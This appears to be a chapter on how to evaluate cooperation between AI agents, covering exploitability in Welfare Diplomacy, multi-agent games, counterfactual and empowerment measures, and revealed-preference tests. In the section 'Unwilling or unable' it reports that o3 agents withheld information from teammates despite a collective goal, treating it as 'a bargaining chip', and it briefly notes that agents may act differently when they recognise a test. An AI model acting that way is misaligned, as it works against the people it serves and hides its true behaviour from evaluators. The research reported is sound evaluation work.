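In the earlier example of ten slots on the shared machine, an assistant that switched from always yielding to always claiming gained 20 jobs against an unconditional yielder and lost 16 against tit for tat. Tit for tat is still slightly exploitable, because an opponent that knows there are ten slots can yield nine times and claim in the last slot, finishing 32 jobs instead of the 30 it would get by always yielding. Exploitability is the gain from the best possible deviation, so testing with any particular exploiter gives only a lower bound.

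The exploiter in Welfare Diplomacy begins by playing like the GPT-4 agent. After three years, or sooner if the other players have only ten units left in total, it switches to a conquest policy that other researchers had trained on ordinary Diplomacy. Once it has captured more than ten centres, or only two years remain, it goes back to playing like GPT-4, disbands its units and collects points. Even a single exploiter benefited from this strategy against the language-model agents.

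These agents disarmed without being ready to fight back, which explains why they did well in self-play and badly against the exploiter. Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified board with at least six players, early disarmament can be a Nash equilibrium, but only if the other players would retaliate against anyone who rearmed. The language-model agents left centres undefended and kept disarming beside aggressive neighbours. They also kept attributing peaceful motives to exploiters long after the attacks began. This hardly matters in self-play, because the neighbours are disarming too.

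The exploitability figure can also mislead. It was lower with two exploiters than with one, even though the pair conquered more of the map, because they had to share their gains and the formula uses the less successful exploiter's gain. The figure also omits the victims' losses. On the shared machine, the constant claimer gains 20 jobs, but the firm whose assistant always yields loses 30.

An exploiter is only one kind of unfamiliar partner. Smith and colleagues tested agents in five kinds of text-based simulation, where characters haggle over prices, choose a pub with friends, decide whether to strike, negotiate an alliance between villages, or play games on a reality show. In "resident" tests, copies of the agent form the majority and a few strangers join them. A group of agents that always yield would do badly if a stranger who always claims joined them. In "visitor" tests, the agent joins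 a majority of strangers. If the strangers take turns, the agent would have to notice the custom and follow it.

The organisers decided in advance which strategies counted as cooperative and based an agent's score on the share of the population that played them. This avoids comparing one character's welfare with another's, but it makes the scores only as good as the organisers' judgement about which strategies are cooperative in each setting.

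Twenty-five teams entered. All had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so they competed on the code they wrote around it. The average score in held-out scenarios was 0.426, on a scale from the lowest score theoretically possible (0) to the highest (1). Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. Several participants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, so some agents may have overfitted to those. Smith and colleagues accept that overfitting may explain the results better than a limit on what language models can do.

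They also labelled each setting with the skills they expected it to need. Labels such as persuasion and coordination were each associated with scores 10 to 20 percentage points lower. I would not read much into the results for individual skills, because persuasion applies to every setting except haggling and coordination applies only to the choice of pub. This makes the effect of a skill hard to separate from the settings' other features.

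### When the rules give selfish agents a reason to cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues used four games. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The other games are a three-player public goods game, a trust game between an investor and a business, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other. Six models played in every combination: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts gave the actions neutral labels and told each agent to maximise its own points.

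When the agents played each game once, all the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected, and the average score was 0.072. Defecting was the best way to follow their instructions, so this result doesn't show that these models are selfish by disposition.

The individual scores are also easy to misread because they measure how well each agent did for itself, and cooperating with defectors lowers them. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games but had the lowest score of the six, −0.132. GPT-5.2 had the highest, 0.143. Only the group's average score indicates how much the group cooperated.

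The researchers then changed the rules in four ways.

- Repetition: the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- Reputation: players meet new partners each round and see their partners' recent history. In one version they also see the history of their partners' past partners.
- Mediation: players can hand their decision to a mediator, whose choice depends on who else has done so.
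- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

All four can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish agent. With an 80% chance of continuing after each round, a repeated game lasts five rounds on average. Against a partner that cooperates until the agent defects, and defects from then on, cooperating throughout the prisoner's dilemma earns an average of 5 × 2 = 10 points, while defecting from the start earns 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. Contracts can work even in a single round. For example, the two firms could agree that an assistant that claims against a yielder must hand over the value of 2.5 jobs. Claiming against a yielder is then worth 2.5 instead of 5, less than the 3 from yielding. Yielding to a claimer is worth 2.5, more than the 1 from claiming back. A wholly selfish assistant would therefore yield whatever the other assistant did.

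Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four kinds of rule can support cooperation in equilibrium, but universal defection remains an equilibrium too. The scores measure how often the models reached the cooperative equilibrium.

| Rules | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's history | 0.321 | not measured |
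| Reputation, longer history | 0.227 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs become more common over 1,000 steps. The models do not learn during the simulation. The score rises because models that play badly under the new rules disappear from the population, so the two columns differ only in the mix of partners.

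Averaging over the games hides large differences between them. Under repetition, the score calculated from the payoffs is 0.89 in the trust game but only 0.33 in the public goods game, where each agent has two partners.

Varying the incentives can show whether agents are responding to them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation barely changed as the chance of another round varied between 70% and 90%. This is consistent with self-interest, because cooperating with the unforgiving partner maximizes an agent's own payoff whenever that chance is at least 50%. A test below 50% would be more informative. In the reputation condition, however, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely, which is the opposite of what the incentives predict. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. They do not seem to have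 used reputations in the way the theory assumes.

*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) cautions that the study compares particular implementations. For example, the agents proposed and voted on their own contracts and mediators, but the reputation rules gave them no way to agree on what counts as good conduct. A different design could change the ranking.

### Unwilling or unable

Unlike a selfish agent in the single-round games, the agents that Yadav and colleagues tested had no reason to defect, since sending information was free and their instructions were to maximise the group's revenue. Even so, the eight models, all from 2025, achieved between 6% and 79% of the scripted result. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17%, and the smaller o3-mini 50%.

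A low score could mean that agents withheld information, or that they failed to ask for it or submit their tasks. Two conditions separate these causes by each automating one side of the exchange. In the Auto-Request condition, the system asks for every missing piece, and the agents decide whether to answer. In the Auto-Fulfill condition, the system answers every request truthfully, and the agents have to ask for the right pieces and submit the finished tasks. The table gives results for six of the models as a percentage of the scripted result.

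| Model | Nothing automated | Auto-Request | Auto-Fulfill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash score similarly when nothing is automated, but for different reasons. GPT-5-mini does almost everything right once the system answers its requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash does well only when the system makes the requests. Without these two controls, an evaluator might have attributed both scores to the same problem.

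Auto-Fulfill is the more convincing control. If an agent finishes 95% of the benchmark when it gets every piece it asks for, it clearly knows how to ask and submit. Auto-Request is harder to interpret. Yadav and colleagues attribute any shortfall in this condition to agents that withhold, delay or alter information. But automating the requests should make the task easier, and o3-mini's result fell from 50% to 17%. When nothing was automated, o3-mini answered 95% of requests. GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests under Auto-Request than without automation (65% against 45%), yet its group finished half as many tasks.

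One possible explanation is that the automatic requests gave the agents more messages than they could handle. The agents still had to submit their own tasks, and o3-mini submitted only 61% of those it could have finished, down from 95%. So Auto-Request probably tests whether agents can handle many requests as well as whether they are willing to answer them.

The researchers searched the agents' written reasoning for phrases about withholding information or using it as leverage, and found them in 39% of the private thoughts of OpenAI's o3 and 0.1% of o3-mini's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no bargaining. A model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice, and a search for phrases will miss some cases. But a difference this large makes unwillingness a much better explanation for o3 than for o3-mini.

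Two further changes help show what limits each model. The first gave senders a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they shared. This raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, as one would expect if o3 could share but had no incentive to. The second added instructions to the prompt telling agents to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. This raised GPT-5-mini's output from 79 tasks to 157.

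Yadav and colleagues interpret the second result as help for models that lack competence. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5-mini well, because the model had already reached 95% under Auto-Fulfill. The policy also contains a direct order to send information on request, and GPT-5-mini may follow a specific order more reliably than a general goal such as maximising the group's revenue.

### How many runs are enough

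Agents in the same game respond to one another, so a game with ten agents gives one independent result, not ten. Long games with many agents are also expensive. Most games of Welfare Diplomacy used more than three million prompt tokens, which limited Mukobi and colleagues to five games per condition. They ran only one game for each set of exploiters and warn that their error bars understate the uncertainty about exploitability. Tewolde and colleagues collected more than 50,000 decisions but repeated each combination of models, game and rules only three times, so they draw conclusions from averages over many combinations.

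Yadav and colleagues ran each condition five times. For DeepSeek-R1 in the standard set-up, they report 93.5 ± 8.7 tasks in one table and 84.4 ± 31.4 in another. With the wider interval, it is unclear whether DeepSeek-R1 did better or worse than o3-mini, which finished 102.8 ± 17.3 tasks. Publishing the result of every run would let readers check such cases.

Running the same models more times does not strengthen claims about models in general. The researchers found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its score (r = 0.16) and concluded that capability does not predict cooperation. But with only eight models, a standard 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. The comparison of o3 with o3-mini does show that a more capable model can do worse.

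### Three explanations for the same score

A well-designed score supports a claim about how close particular agents came to the best possible result on an assigned objective, given their instructions, partners and rules. Explaining their performance takes further tests. Suppose an evaluator tells two assistants to finish as many jobs as possible in total, and they get a perfect score by both yielding in every slot. Each may have yielded because it was following the prompt, because it gives weight to the other firm whatever its prompt says, or because it never noticed that claiming would finish more jobs for its own firm.

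Two controls distinguish between these explanations. The evaluator can change the goal to "finish as many of your own firm's jobs as you can" and keep everything else the same. Separately, the evaluator can ask the assistant which action would finish the most jobs for its own firm.

| Why it yielded | With the selfish goal | Answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| willing to help whatever the prompt | yields | claim |
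| following the prompt | claims | claim |
| did not see the selfish option | yields | yield, or no clear answer |

Changing the goal distinguishes obedience from both willingness and failure to see the selfish option, and the question distinguishes that failure from both willingness and obedience. The results will not always be this clear. An assistant may care about the other firm and still obey an explicit order to ignore it, so a version of the prompt with no goal is also worth running. An assistant may also answer the question correctly but overlook the selfish option during a long game, or behave differently because it recognises a test.

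The published scores do not rule out some of these explanations. Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents a selfish goal and Yadav and colleagues gave theirs a collective one, so comparing the two sets of scores cannot show how much either goal mattered. In Welfare Diplomacy, the agents had a selfish goal and disarmed anyway, which looks like willingness to cooperate. However, Mukobi and colleagues first tried to build their exploiters by prompting language models, which was much less effective than using the trained conquest policy. Models that are poor at exploiting others when told to may have kept the peace because they saw no profitable way to break it. The study's competence check would not detect this, since it measures whether the agents produce readable output, give legal orders and occupy the available centres.

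A similar check is useful when agents cooperate for what looks like a good reason. In a follow-up that Tewolde describes, the researchers told agents how similar their decisions were to their partner's. A selfish agent might reason that a very similar partner will make the same choice, so if it cooperates, both probably will. Cooperation generally rose with the reported similarity. But it changed little when the researchers replaced meaningful similarity scores with arbitrary ones, so the agents were responding to the score without checking whether it was informative about their partner.

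## Comparing behaviour with what a self-interested agent would have done

An evaluator can also measure the difference an agent's actions made without determining its motives. Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026), in *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*, define cooperation by comparing the outcome with the one a self-interested actor would have brought about in similar circumstances. By this standard, an assistant that yields is cooperating if the group does better than it would have with a selfish assistant in the same position. It doesn't matter whether it yielded out of concern for the other firm, out of obedience to its prompt, or by mistake.

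### Replacing the agent with a selfish one

Barnett and colleagues work with stochastic games, in which the agents' joint actions and chance determine the situation they face next. They treat the other agents' behaviour as part of the environment, which reduces the game to a Markov decision process, a standard model of a single agent making a series of choices. A computer can then solve for the actions that best serve a self-interested agent. The evaluator compares outcomes within a chosen period and region of the environment. They applied the measure to a range of behaviours in predator-prey games and in social dilemmas, where each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

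The alternative is to decide in advance which behaviour is cooperative. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) starts from two sets of policies (rules for choosing actions), one for cooperation and one for defection. Its definition requires the agents' total reward to be higher when an agent cooperates than when it defects. In the shared machine example, both approaches count yielding as cooperation. They differ if two simultaneous claims crash the machine and lose each firm one finished job. Yielding to a claimer then brings 0, while claiming brings −1, so a selfish assistant would yield too. Yielding still fits the definition of the cooperative policy, but yielding to a claimer no longer counts as cooperation when compared with what a selfish assistant would do.

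Contracts have a similar effect. Under the earlier 2.5-job contract, a selfish assistant always yields, so two yielding assistants finish six jobs between them but score zero on this kind of measure. The measure is useful for comparing agents under the same rules, but it can mislead evaluators comparing different rules, because unselfishness adds less when the rules are good.

The evaluator doesn't need to know the evaluated agent's objective but still needs payoffs. They need a payoff for the self-interested actor to work out what it would do, and payoffs for everyone affected to compare the outcomes. The first is easy to defend because the actor is hypothetical, so the evaluator can choose its goal. The payoffs for everyone else raise the earlier questions about whose interests count and what those interests are.

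### Credit for being exploited

The shared machine illustrates how such a measure can behave, though the measure used here is not Barnett and colleagues' formula. It is the total number of jobs the two firms finish in a slot, minus the total they would have finished if the assistant had made its selfish best reply and the other assistant's move had stayed the same. The selfish best reply is always to claim, so claiming scores 0.

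| Other assistant | Total if this one yields | Total if this one claims | Score for yielding | Own firm loses | Other firm gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yields | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| claims | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

An assistant gets three times as much credit for giving way to a claimer as for matching a yielder's restraint, because giving way to a claimer harms its own firm less and helps the other firm more.

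Whether this is a fault depends on how the evaluator uses the measure. It correctly measures how much the assistant added to the total, because the two firms together finish three more jobs. But an evaluator who used it to choose which assistant to deploy would favour assistants that others can exploit, and the firm paying for the assistant would finish no jobs.

One remedy is to replace the total with the Nash product. Yielding to a yielder then raises the product from 0 to 9, for a score of 9, while yielding to a claimer lowers it from 1 to 0, for a score of −1. This version penalises being exploited, but the penalty depends on where the payoff scale's zero is set. If each firm were also guaranteed one job per slot on another machine, the scores would be 10 and 2, and yielding to a claimer would count as cooperation again.

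A better remedy is to keep the total and report exploitability next to it. The table shows each assistant's illustrative score over ten slots and its exploitability from the earlier ten-slot example.

| Assistant | Score against a constant yielder | Score against a constant claimer | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| always yields | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| tit for tat | 10 | 3 | 2 |

Both assistants add the same amount to the total when their partner is cooperative. Against a claimer, the unconditional yielder adds far more than the other assistant, but an opponent can also gain ten times as much by exploiting it. An evaluator could combine the two numbers, but would have to decide how many extra jobs justify a given amount of exploitability. Reporting them separately leaves that decision to the firm, which bears the consequences.

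### What stays fixed in the comparison

Holding the other assistant's behaviour fixed has a clear meaning in a single slot. Over several slots, it could mean fixing either the moves the other assistant made or the rule it used to choose them. Suppose an assistant yields in all ten slots to a partner playing tit for tat, and the two firms finish 60 jobs in total. The assistant's score depends on which self-interested actor the evaluator compares it with.

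| Self-interested actor | What it does | Total jobs | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| plans for all ten slots against tit for tat | yields nine times, then claims | 59 | 1 |
| faces a fixed record of ten yields | claims every time | 50 | 10 |
| plans one slot at a time against tit for tat | claims every time and provokes the partner | 23 | 37 |

The same behaviour can look barely cooperative or extremely cooperative, depending on how far ahead the self-interested actor used for comparison plans. An actor that plans for all ten slots sees that claiming early would provoke its partner, so it yields almost as often as the real assistant. A short-sighted actor sets a standard that nearly any sensible assistant would beat. Evaluators should therefore report how far ahead their self-interested actor plans. They should also hold the partner's decision rule fixed if they can, because a record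 of moves doesn't show how the partner would have responded to different behaviour.

When the partner is a language model, no written rule specifies how it will respond to each move. The evaluator can instead save the conversation before each choice, restart the partner from that point, and try a different move. The partner may respond differently to the same move, so each comparison takes many runs.

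This comparison is also problematic when an agent loses nothing by helping, as in the experiment in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, because self-interest then doesn't determine what the benchmark agent would do. Every useful message counts as cooperation if the evaluator assumes that the benchmark agent would withhold information, but none does if the evaluator assumes it would send it.

### Dividing credit between agents

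Judging each agent separately can also leave some of the benefit uncredited. When both assistants yield, each scores 1, for a total of 2, but the firms finish four more jobs than they would if both assistants claimed. Each assistant is credited only with what its yielding adds when the other also yields, which is less than it would add if the other claimed.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) presents a method for dividing responsibility that could help here. The method measures, in retrospect, how responsible each agent in a stochastic game is for the outcome of the strategies the agents followed. It divides this responsibility using the Shapley value, which averages what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join.

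In the example of the jobs on the machine, the first assistant to switch from claiming to yielding raises the total from 2 to 5, and the second raises it from 5 to 6. Each assistant goes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets credit for (3 + 1)/2 = 2 jobs, and together they get credit for all four extra jobs. If only one assistant yields, it gets credit for 3. Exploited yielding still gets more credit than mutual yielding, but the ratio falls from 3:1 to 3:2.

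### Whether team members rely on each other

When a team shares a goal, there is no selfish alternative to compare its members' behaviour with, but the team can still do well even if its members hardly interact. Biswas, Palod and colleagues studied this problem in teams of humans and trained AI agents. They criticise the usual practice of judging such teams by task performance alone, and argue that participants' opinions give only limited insight into how well the team cooperated. They propose measuring "constructive interdependence", or how much members rely on each other's actions to achieve the shared goal.

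For example, two assistants might share the goal of finishing six jobs, each of which needs its own data file. In one team, each assistant prepares three files and runs the three jobs that use them. In another, one assistant prepares all six files and the other runs all six jobs. Both teams get a perfect task score, but only the second team has an assistant that depends on the other's work.

Biswas and colleagues found that trained agents could earn high task rewards while their teams showed very little interdependence. High rewards on easier tasks may therefore not show whether an agent can work with a person on a task that neither could do alone, since an agent that works around its human partner may score as well on those easier tasks as one that cooperates.

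However, more interdependence isn't always better. If handing over the files takes time, the team that divides the work by stages may be slower than the team whose members work separately. Relying on a partner's work also doesn't show that the partner made the team better off. The assistant that ran the jobs used its partner's files, but it might have prepared them just as quickly itself, so the evaluator still has to estimate what would have happened without the partner's help.

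### Intending to help and actually helping

*Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, by Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, includes such estimates in a model of how people assign responsibility. To show that intention and effect can differ, it gives the example of a young child who wants to help with the shopping but slows a parent down.

In their experiments, people watched animations of two agents on a grid. A red agent tried to reach a star before time ran out, and a blue agent tried to help or hinder it by moving a box. To infer blue's intention, the model works out which goal would best explain blue's moves, a method known as inverse planning. To estimate blue's effect, it removes blue from the scene, simulates red's route many times, and records how often the result changes. It then combines the two:

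Responsibility = α + β₁ × Intention + β₂ × Counterfactual

The numbers α, β₁ and β₂ come from fitting the formula to people's ratings.

In the first experiment, four groups of 50 people watched the same 30 scenarios. Each group answered a different question: what blue intended, whether red would have succeeded without blue, how much effort blue made, or how responsible blue was for the result. The researchers then tried to predict the responsibility ratings from the other groups' answers. Intention and counterfactual ratings together had a correlation of 0.93 with responsibility, compared with 0.90 for intention alone and 0.68 for the counterfactual alone. The counterfactual ratings therefore added little to the overall correlation, but they explained some clear differences. For example, people gave blue similar ratings for intention and effort in two scenarios, but held blue more responsible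 for red's success in the one where red needed the help.

The second experiment allowed blue to deceive. In one scenario, blue picked up a box as if to clear the way and then left it where it was, so red had to turn back and ran out of time. The counterfactual alone now predicted the average responsibility rating slightly better than intention alone (correlations of 0.86 and 0.83), and the two together reached 0.92. But the combined model was the best fit for only 14 of the 50 individuals, compared with 30 of 50 in the first experiment, so the high correlation doesn't mean that most people combined the two. Wu and colleagues suggest that people found both intentions and counterfactuals harder to judge and so differed in which they relied on.

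A third experiment tested how responsible people hold red, the agent that receives the help or hindrance. Red failed in every scenario, either because it ignored help or because blue obstructed it. Participants who had also watched an earlier round in which blue behaved the same way rated red's responsibility at 72.7 out of 100, compared with 44.0 among those who had not, and held blue somewhat less responsible. People might also partly blame an assistant that keeps yielding to a rival it has already seen claim.

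These experiments describe how people assign responsibility. An evaluator doesn't have to assign it the same way, but the practice of estimating intention and effect separately carries over. To infer blue's intention, the evaluator must assume that blue plans sensibly. Estimating blue's effect doesn't require that assumption, but it does require knowing what red wants and how red would have acted alone.

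Wu and colleagues compare blue's behaviour with blue's absence, whereas Barnett and colleagues compare an agent with a selfish actor in its place. In the shared-machine example, these benchmarks give different results for the same move. Suppose firm B's assistant claims and, if firm A had no assistant, the slot would be free and B would finish 5 jobs.

| Assistant A's move | Firm B's jobs | Compared with a selfish A | Compared with no A |
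|---|---|---|---|
| yields | 5 | 4 more | no difference |
| claims | 1 | no difference | 4 fewer |

A's assistant can help B but never hinder it if the benchmark is a selfish assistant, and can hinder B but never help it if the benchmark is no assistant at all. The selfish benchmark is the natural one if firm A has as much right to the machine as firm B, because A's assistant then gives up something its firm could have used by staying off it. If the machine belongs to firm B, absence makes more sense as the benchmark, because staying off the machine is no favour. Wu and colleagues list other benchmarks, such as a "reasonable" person in the agent's place, and regard how people choose among them as an open question.

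### Counting options instead of payoffs

The evaluator may not know what the affected party wants. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained agents to help another agent, the leader, by giving it more choice about its future. They reason that many goals require some of the same things, such as resources or freedom of movement, so a leader that can reach more states is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever it is. They cite a theorem by Turner and colleagues that, under certain symmetry conditions, most reward functions favour actions that keep more options open, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular leader benefits.

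They measure choice in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader can be in after n steps.
- Entropic choice is −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the leader is in state s after n steps. It is larger when the leader's future is more varied.
- Immediate choice applies the same formula to the probabilities of the leader's next actions.

Suppose assistant B can run a job in any of four slots. If it is equally likely to choose each, its entropic choice is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it chooses one slot 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, its entropic choice drops to about 0.24 bits. Its discrete choice is 4 in both cases. The entropy-based measures thus depend on the leader's preferences as well as its options, so a leader with a strong preference appears to have little choice. Discrete choice avoids this problem, but counting states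 is impractical in large environments.

With two agents, a helper could also increase the variety of future states just by moving around. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore calculate the leader's entropic choice with the helper's actions taken as given, which excludes variety caused by the helper's own movements.

In one test, a door separates the leader from an apple, and the door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper gets no reward when the leader reaches the apple, but opening the door gives the leader more places to go. Across three kinds of environment, helpers that maximised the leader's options did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. The researchers measured success by the leader's reward, which the helpers had not seen in training. An evaluator could likewise test an option-based measure where people's goals are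 known before relying on it where they are unknown.

The shared machine example shows why such a test is necessary. If assistant A yields, assistant B can finish either 3 jobs or 5. If A claims, B can finish either 0 or 1. B has two options in both cases, so counting options misses the difference between A's moves, which matters a great deal to firm B.

More options can also leave the firm worse off. Suppose firm B has one job, due at midnight, and assistant A can free either one slot tonight or three slots tomorrow. Freeing three slots gives B more choice, but B misses its deadline. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates an agent's effect on its teammates from their policies alone. It gives a similar example, in which a key allows extra movements that don't help an agent reach its goal.

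Variety can also come from chance. If the machine assigned B's job at random to one of four slots, B's entropic choice would be 2 bits even though B had no control over the slot. A related quantity, empowerment, measures an agent's capacity to affect its environment and subtracts the variety that remains once the agent's actions are known. Here all 2 bits remain, so B's empowerment is zero. Franzmeyer and colleagues chose not to use empowerment because estimating it requires knowing the leader's possible actions and having a simulator of the environment. It is also often infeasible to compute in large environments.

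An evaluator who measures empowerment still has to decide whose options count. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) show in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that an assistant that increases its user's empowerment can reduce a bystander's. They found this in between 27% and 96% of the grid environments they generated, and it depended strongly on the assistant's objective and capability. On the shared machine, assistant A could increase firm B's options by reserving for it the leftover time that firm C relies on. An evaluator who counted only B's options would record this as help, even if C could no longer run any jobs.

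## Testing whether an agent's choices fit any utility function

Evaluators can score an agent's effects on others without knowing what it prefers. But to explain or predict its choices, they need to know its preferences, which they usually have to infer from its past choices. The first step is to check whether any utility function fits those choices.

Economists base this check on revealed preference. If an agent takes one option when it could have had another, it reveals that it likes the first at least as much as the second.

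### A test with prices

Suppose firm A's assistant gets 10 tokens to spend on machine hours for firms A and B. The evaluator sets the prices, and the assistant decides how many hours to buy for each firm. The bundle (2, 4) means 2 hours for firm A and 4 for firm B.

| Price of an hour for A | Price of an hour for B | Assistant's choice | Cost of that choice | Cost of its other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
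| 1 | 2 | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

At the first prices, the assistant chose (2, 4) when it could have bought (4, 2) and had 2 tokens left for extra hours. At the second prices, it chose (4, 2) when it could have bought (2, 4) and had tokens left. If it always prefers more hours to fewer, these choices imply that it strictly prefers each bundle to the other, so no utility function fits them.

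An assistant that was indifferent to everything could choose anything without contradicting itself, so the test has to assume that the assistant prefers more hours, or that an agent has some use for leftover tokens.

With more than two choices, a contradiction can run through a chain of bundles. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) covers chains of any length. Let x_t be the bundle chosen in round t, and let p_t·x be the cost of any bundle x at that round's prices. Then x_t is directly revealed preferred to x_s if p_t·x_s ≤ p_t·x_t, meaning that the agent could have afforded x_s when it chose x_t. It is revealed preferred to x_s if a chain of such comparisons leads from one to the other. GARP is the following condition:

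If x_t is revealed preferred to x_s, then p_s·x_t ≥ p_s·x_s.

In other words, the agent must never buy a bundle when one that it has revealed to be at least as good costs less.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, concave utility function that increases with quantity could have produced them. Both conditions are also equivalent to the existence of numbers u_t and λ_t, with every λ_t positive, such that for all pairs of rounds

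u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).

Here u_t is the utility of the bundle chosen in round t, and λ_t is roughly the utility that one more token would have added in that round. In the example, the bundle chosen in each round cost 2 tokens more than the other bundle at that round's prices. The inequalities become u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂, so each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible. If the assistant had chosen (4, 3) and then (3, 4), neither bundle would have been affordable in the other round, and setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 would satisfy the inequalities.

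Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends theorems of this kind for evaluating language models because they give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. An agent whose choices violate GARP is not maximising any such utility function, and if the choices satisfy GARP, no further test of them could rule out that the agent is maximising one. Checking a few selected properties does not guarantee this.

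To run the test, the evaluator:

1. draws several sets of prices and puts each to the assistant in a new conversation, with the same role and instructions;
2. records the bundle it buys each time;
3. works out, for every pair of rounds, whether the bundle from one was affordable in the other;
4. looks for cycles in which at least one bundle was strictly cheaper than the one the assistant chose;
5. measures how serious any violations are.

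Keeping the role fixed matters because a model playing an economist need not share the tastes of one playing a biotechnology expert. Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found much lower compliance with GARP when prompts assigned such specialist roles. But if only the wording of the question changes, with prices and hours the same, and the model chooses differently, Andrews counts any resulting violation against the model.

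### Measuring the size of a violation

The usual measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), a number from 0 to 1. The evaluator multiplies every budget by a fraction e and counts x_t as directly revealed preferred to x_s only if p_t·x_s ≤ e × p_t·x_t. The CCEI is the largest e at which the violations disappear (strictly, the upper limit of such values). In the example, the rejected bundle cost 8 when the chosen one cost 10. Both comparisons count and contradict each other when e is above 0.8, but the contradiction disappears at 0.8, so that is the CCEI.

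A CCEI of 1 does not always mean that the choices satisfy GARP. Suppose an assistant has 10 tokens to spend in each round, and an hour for firm A always costs 1 token. In the first round, an hour for firm B also costs 1, and the assistant buys 10 hours for firm A and none for firm B, written (10, 0). In the second round, an hour for firm B costs 2, and it buys (4, 3). These choices violate GARP, because (10, 0) was affordable in the second round and (4, 3) cost only 7 tokens in the first. But (10, 0) costs exactly 10 tokens in the second round, so the CCEI is still 1, because shrinking that budget by any amount makes (10, 0) unaffordable and removes the violation.

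Andrews points out this weakness and proves that such ties have probability zero if the evaluator draws all the prices independently from continuous distributions and either fixes the budget or draws it independently of the prices. The proof also assumes that each choice depends only on that round's prices and budget, and that the agent spends its whole budget. These conditions matter for tests of cooperation because, if the evaluator fixes the price of the agent's own share, ties will occur whenever the agent keeps everything for itself.

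Money pump indices avoid the problem. They measure how much a trader could extract from an agent by exploiting its inconsistencies. In the first example, the trader could buy each bundle where it costs 8 and sell it to the assistant where the assistant pays 10, making 4 tokens in total. One version of the index divides this profit by the assistant's total spending of 20, which gives 0.2. For the assistant that is generous only when giving is expensive, the same calculation gives 3/20 = 0.15, so the index detects the violation that the CCEI misses.

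However, these indices can jump when a choice barely changes. If the assistant had bought (9.99, 0.01) instead of (10, 0), the bundle would have cost 10.01 tokens in the second round, just over the budget. With no violation, the index would drop from 0.15 to 0. Andrews considers this a drawback for training, where a smooth penalty is easier to reduce. For evaluation, it seems reasonable to report both the CCEI and whether GARP holds exactly.

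### Whether random choices would pass

A passing result means little if the budgets gave the agent few chances to fail. The table shows how often a program would satisfy GARP if it spent all its tokens each time by picking a point on the budget line uniformly at random.

| Budgets | How often random choices pass |
|---|---|
| same prices, with 10 tokens and then 20 | 100% |
| 10 tokens each time, only B's price changes | 100% |
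| prices 1 and 2, then 2 and 1, asked once each | 89% |
| the same two budgets, asked five times each | 25% |
| the same two budgets, asked ten times each | 3% |

In the first two designs, one budget lies inside the other. The agent can nearly always afford its choice from the smaller budget when it has the larger one, but not the reverse, so it can contradict itself only through an exact tie. The second design is an obvious way to study how an agent responds to the cost of helping, but it barely tests consistency.

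In the third design, the budget lines cross. A random choice from either budget is affordable under the other a third of the time. A violation requires this to be true of both choices, which happens a ninth of the time. The program, choosing at random, would average a CCEI of about 0.98 on these two budgets, so that score could look impressive even though random choice achieves it.

An evaluator should therefore run a random program on the same budgets the agent faced, and report how often the program passes and its CCEI. If random choice usually passes, the evaluator needs more budgets that cross, or more questions about each.

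Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) found an average CCEI above 0.997 for GPT-3.5 in each of four domains (risk, time, social preferences and food), higher than people scored in comparable experiments. Andrews accepts that the tests had enough power for the study's purposes, but notes that they used only two goods and relatively few budgets. Evaluators can ask a language model far more questions than they can ask a person, so they have little reason to stop at an easy test.

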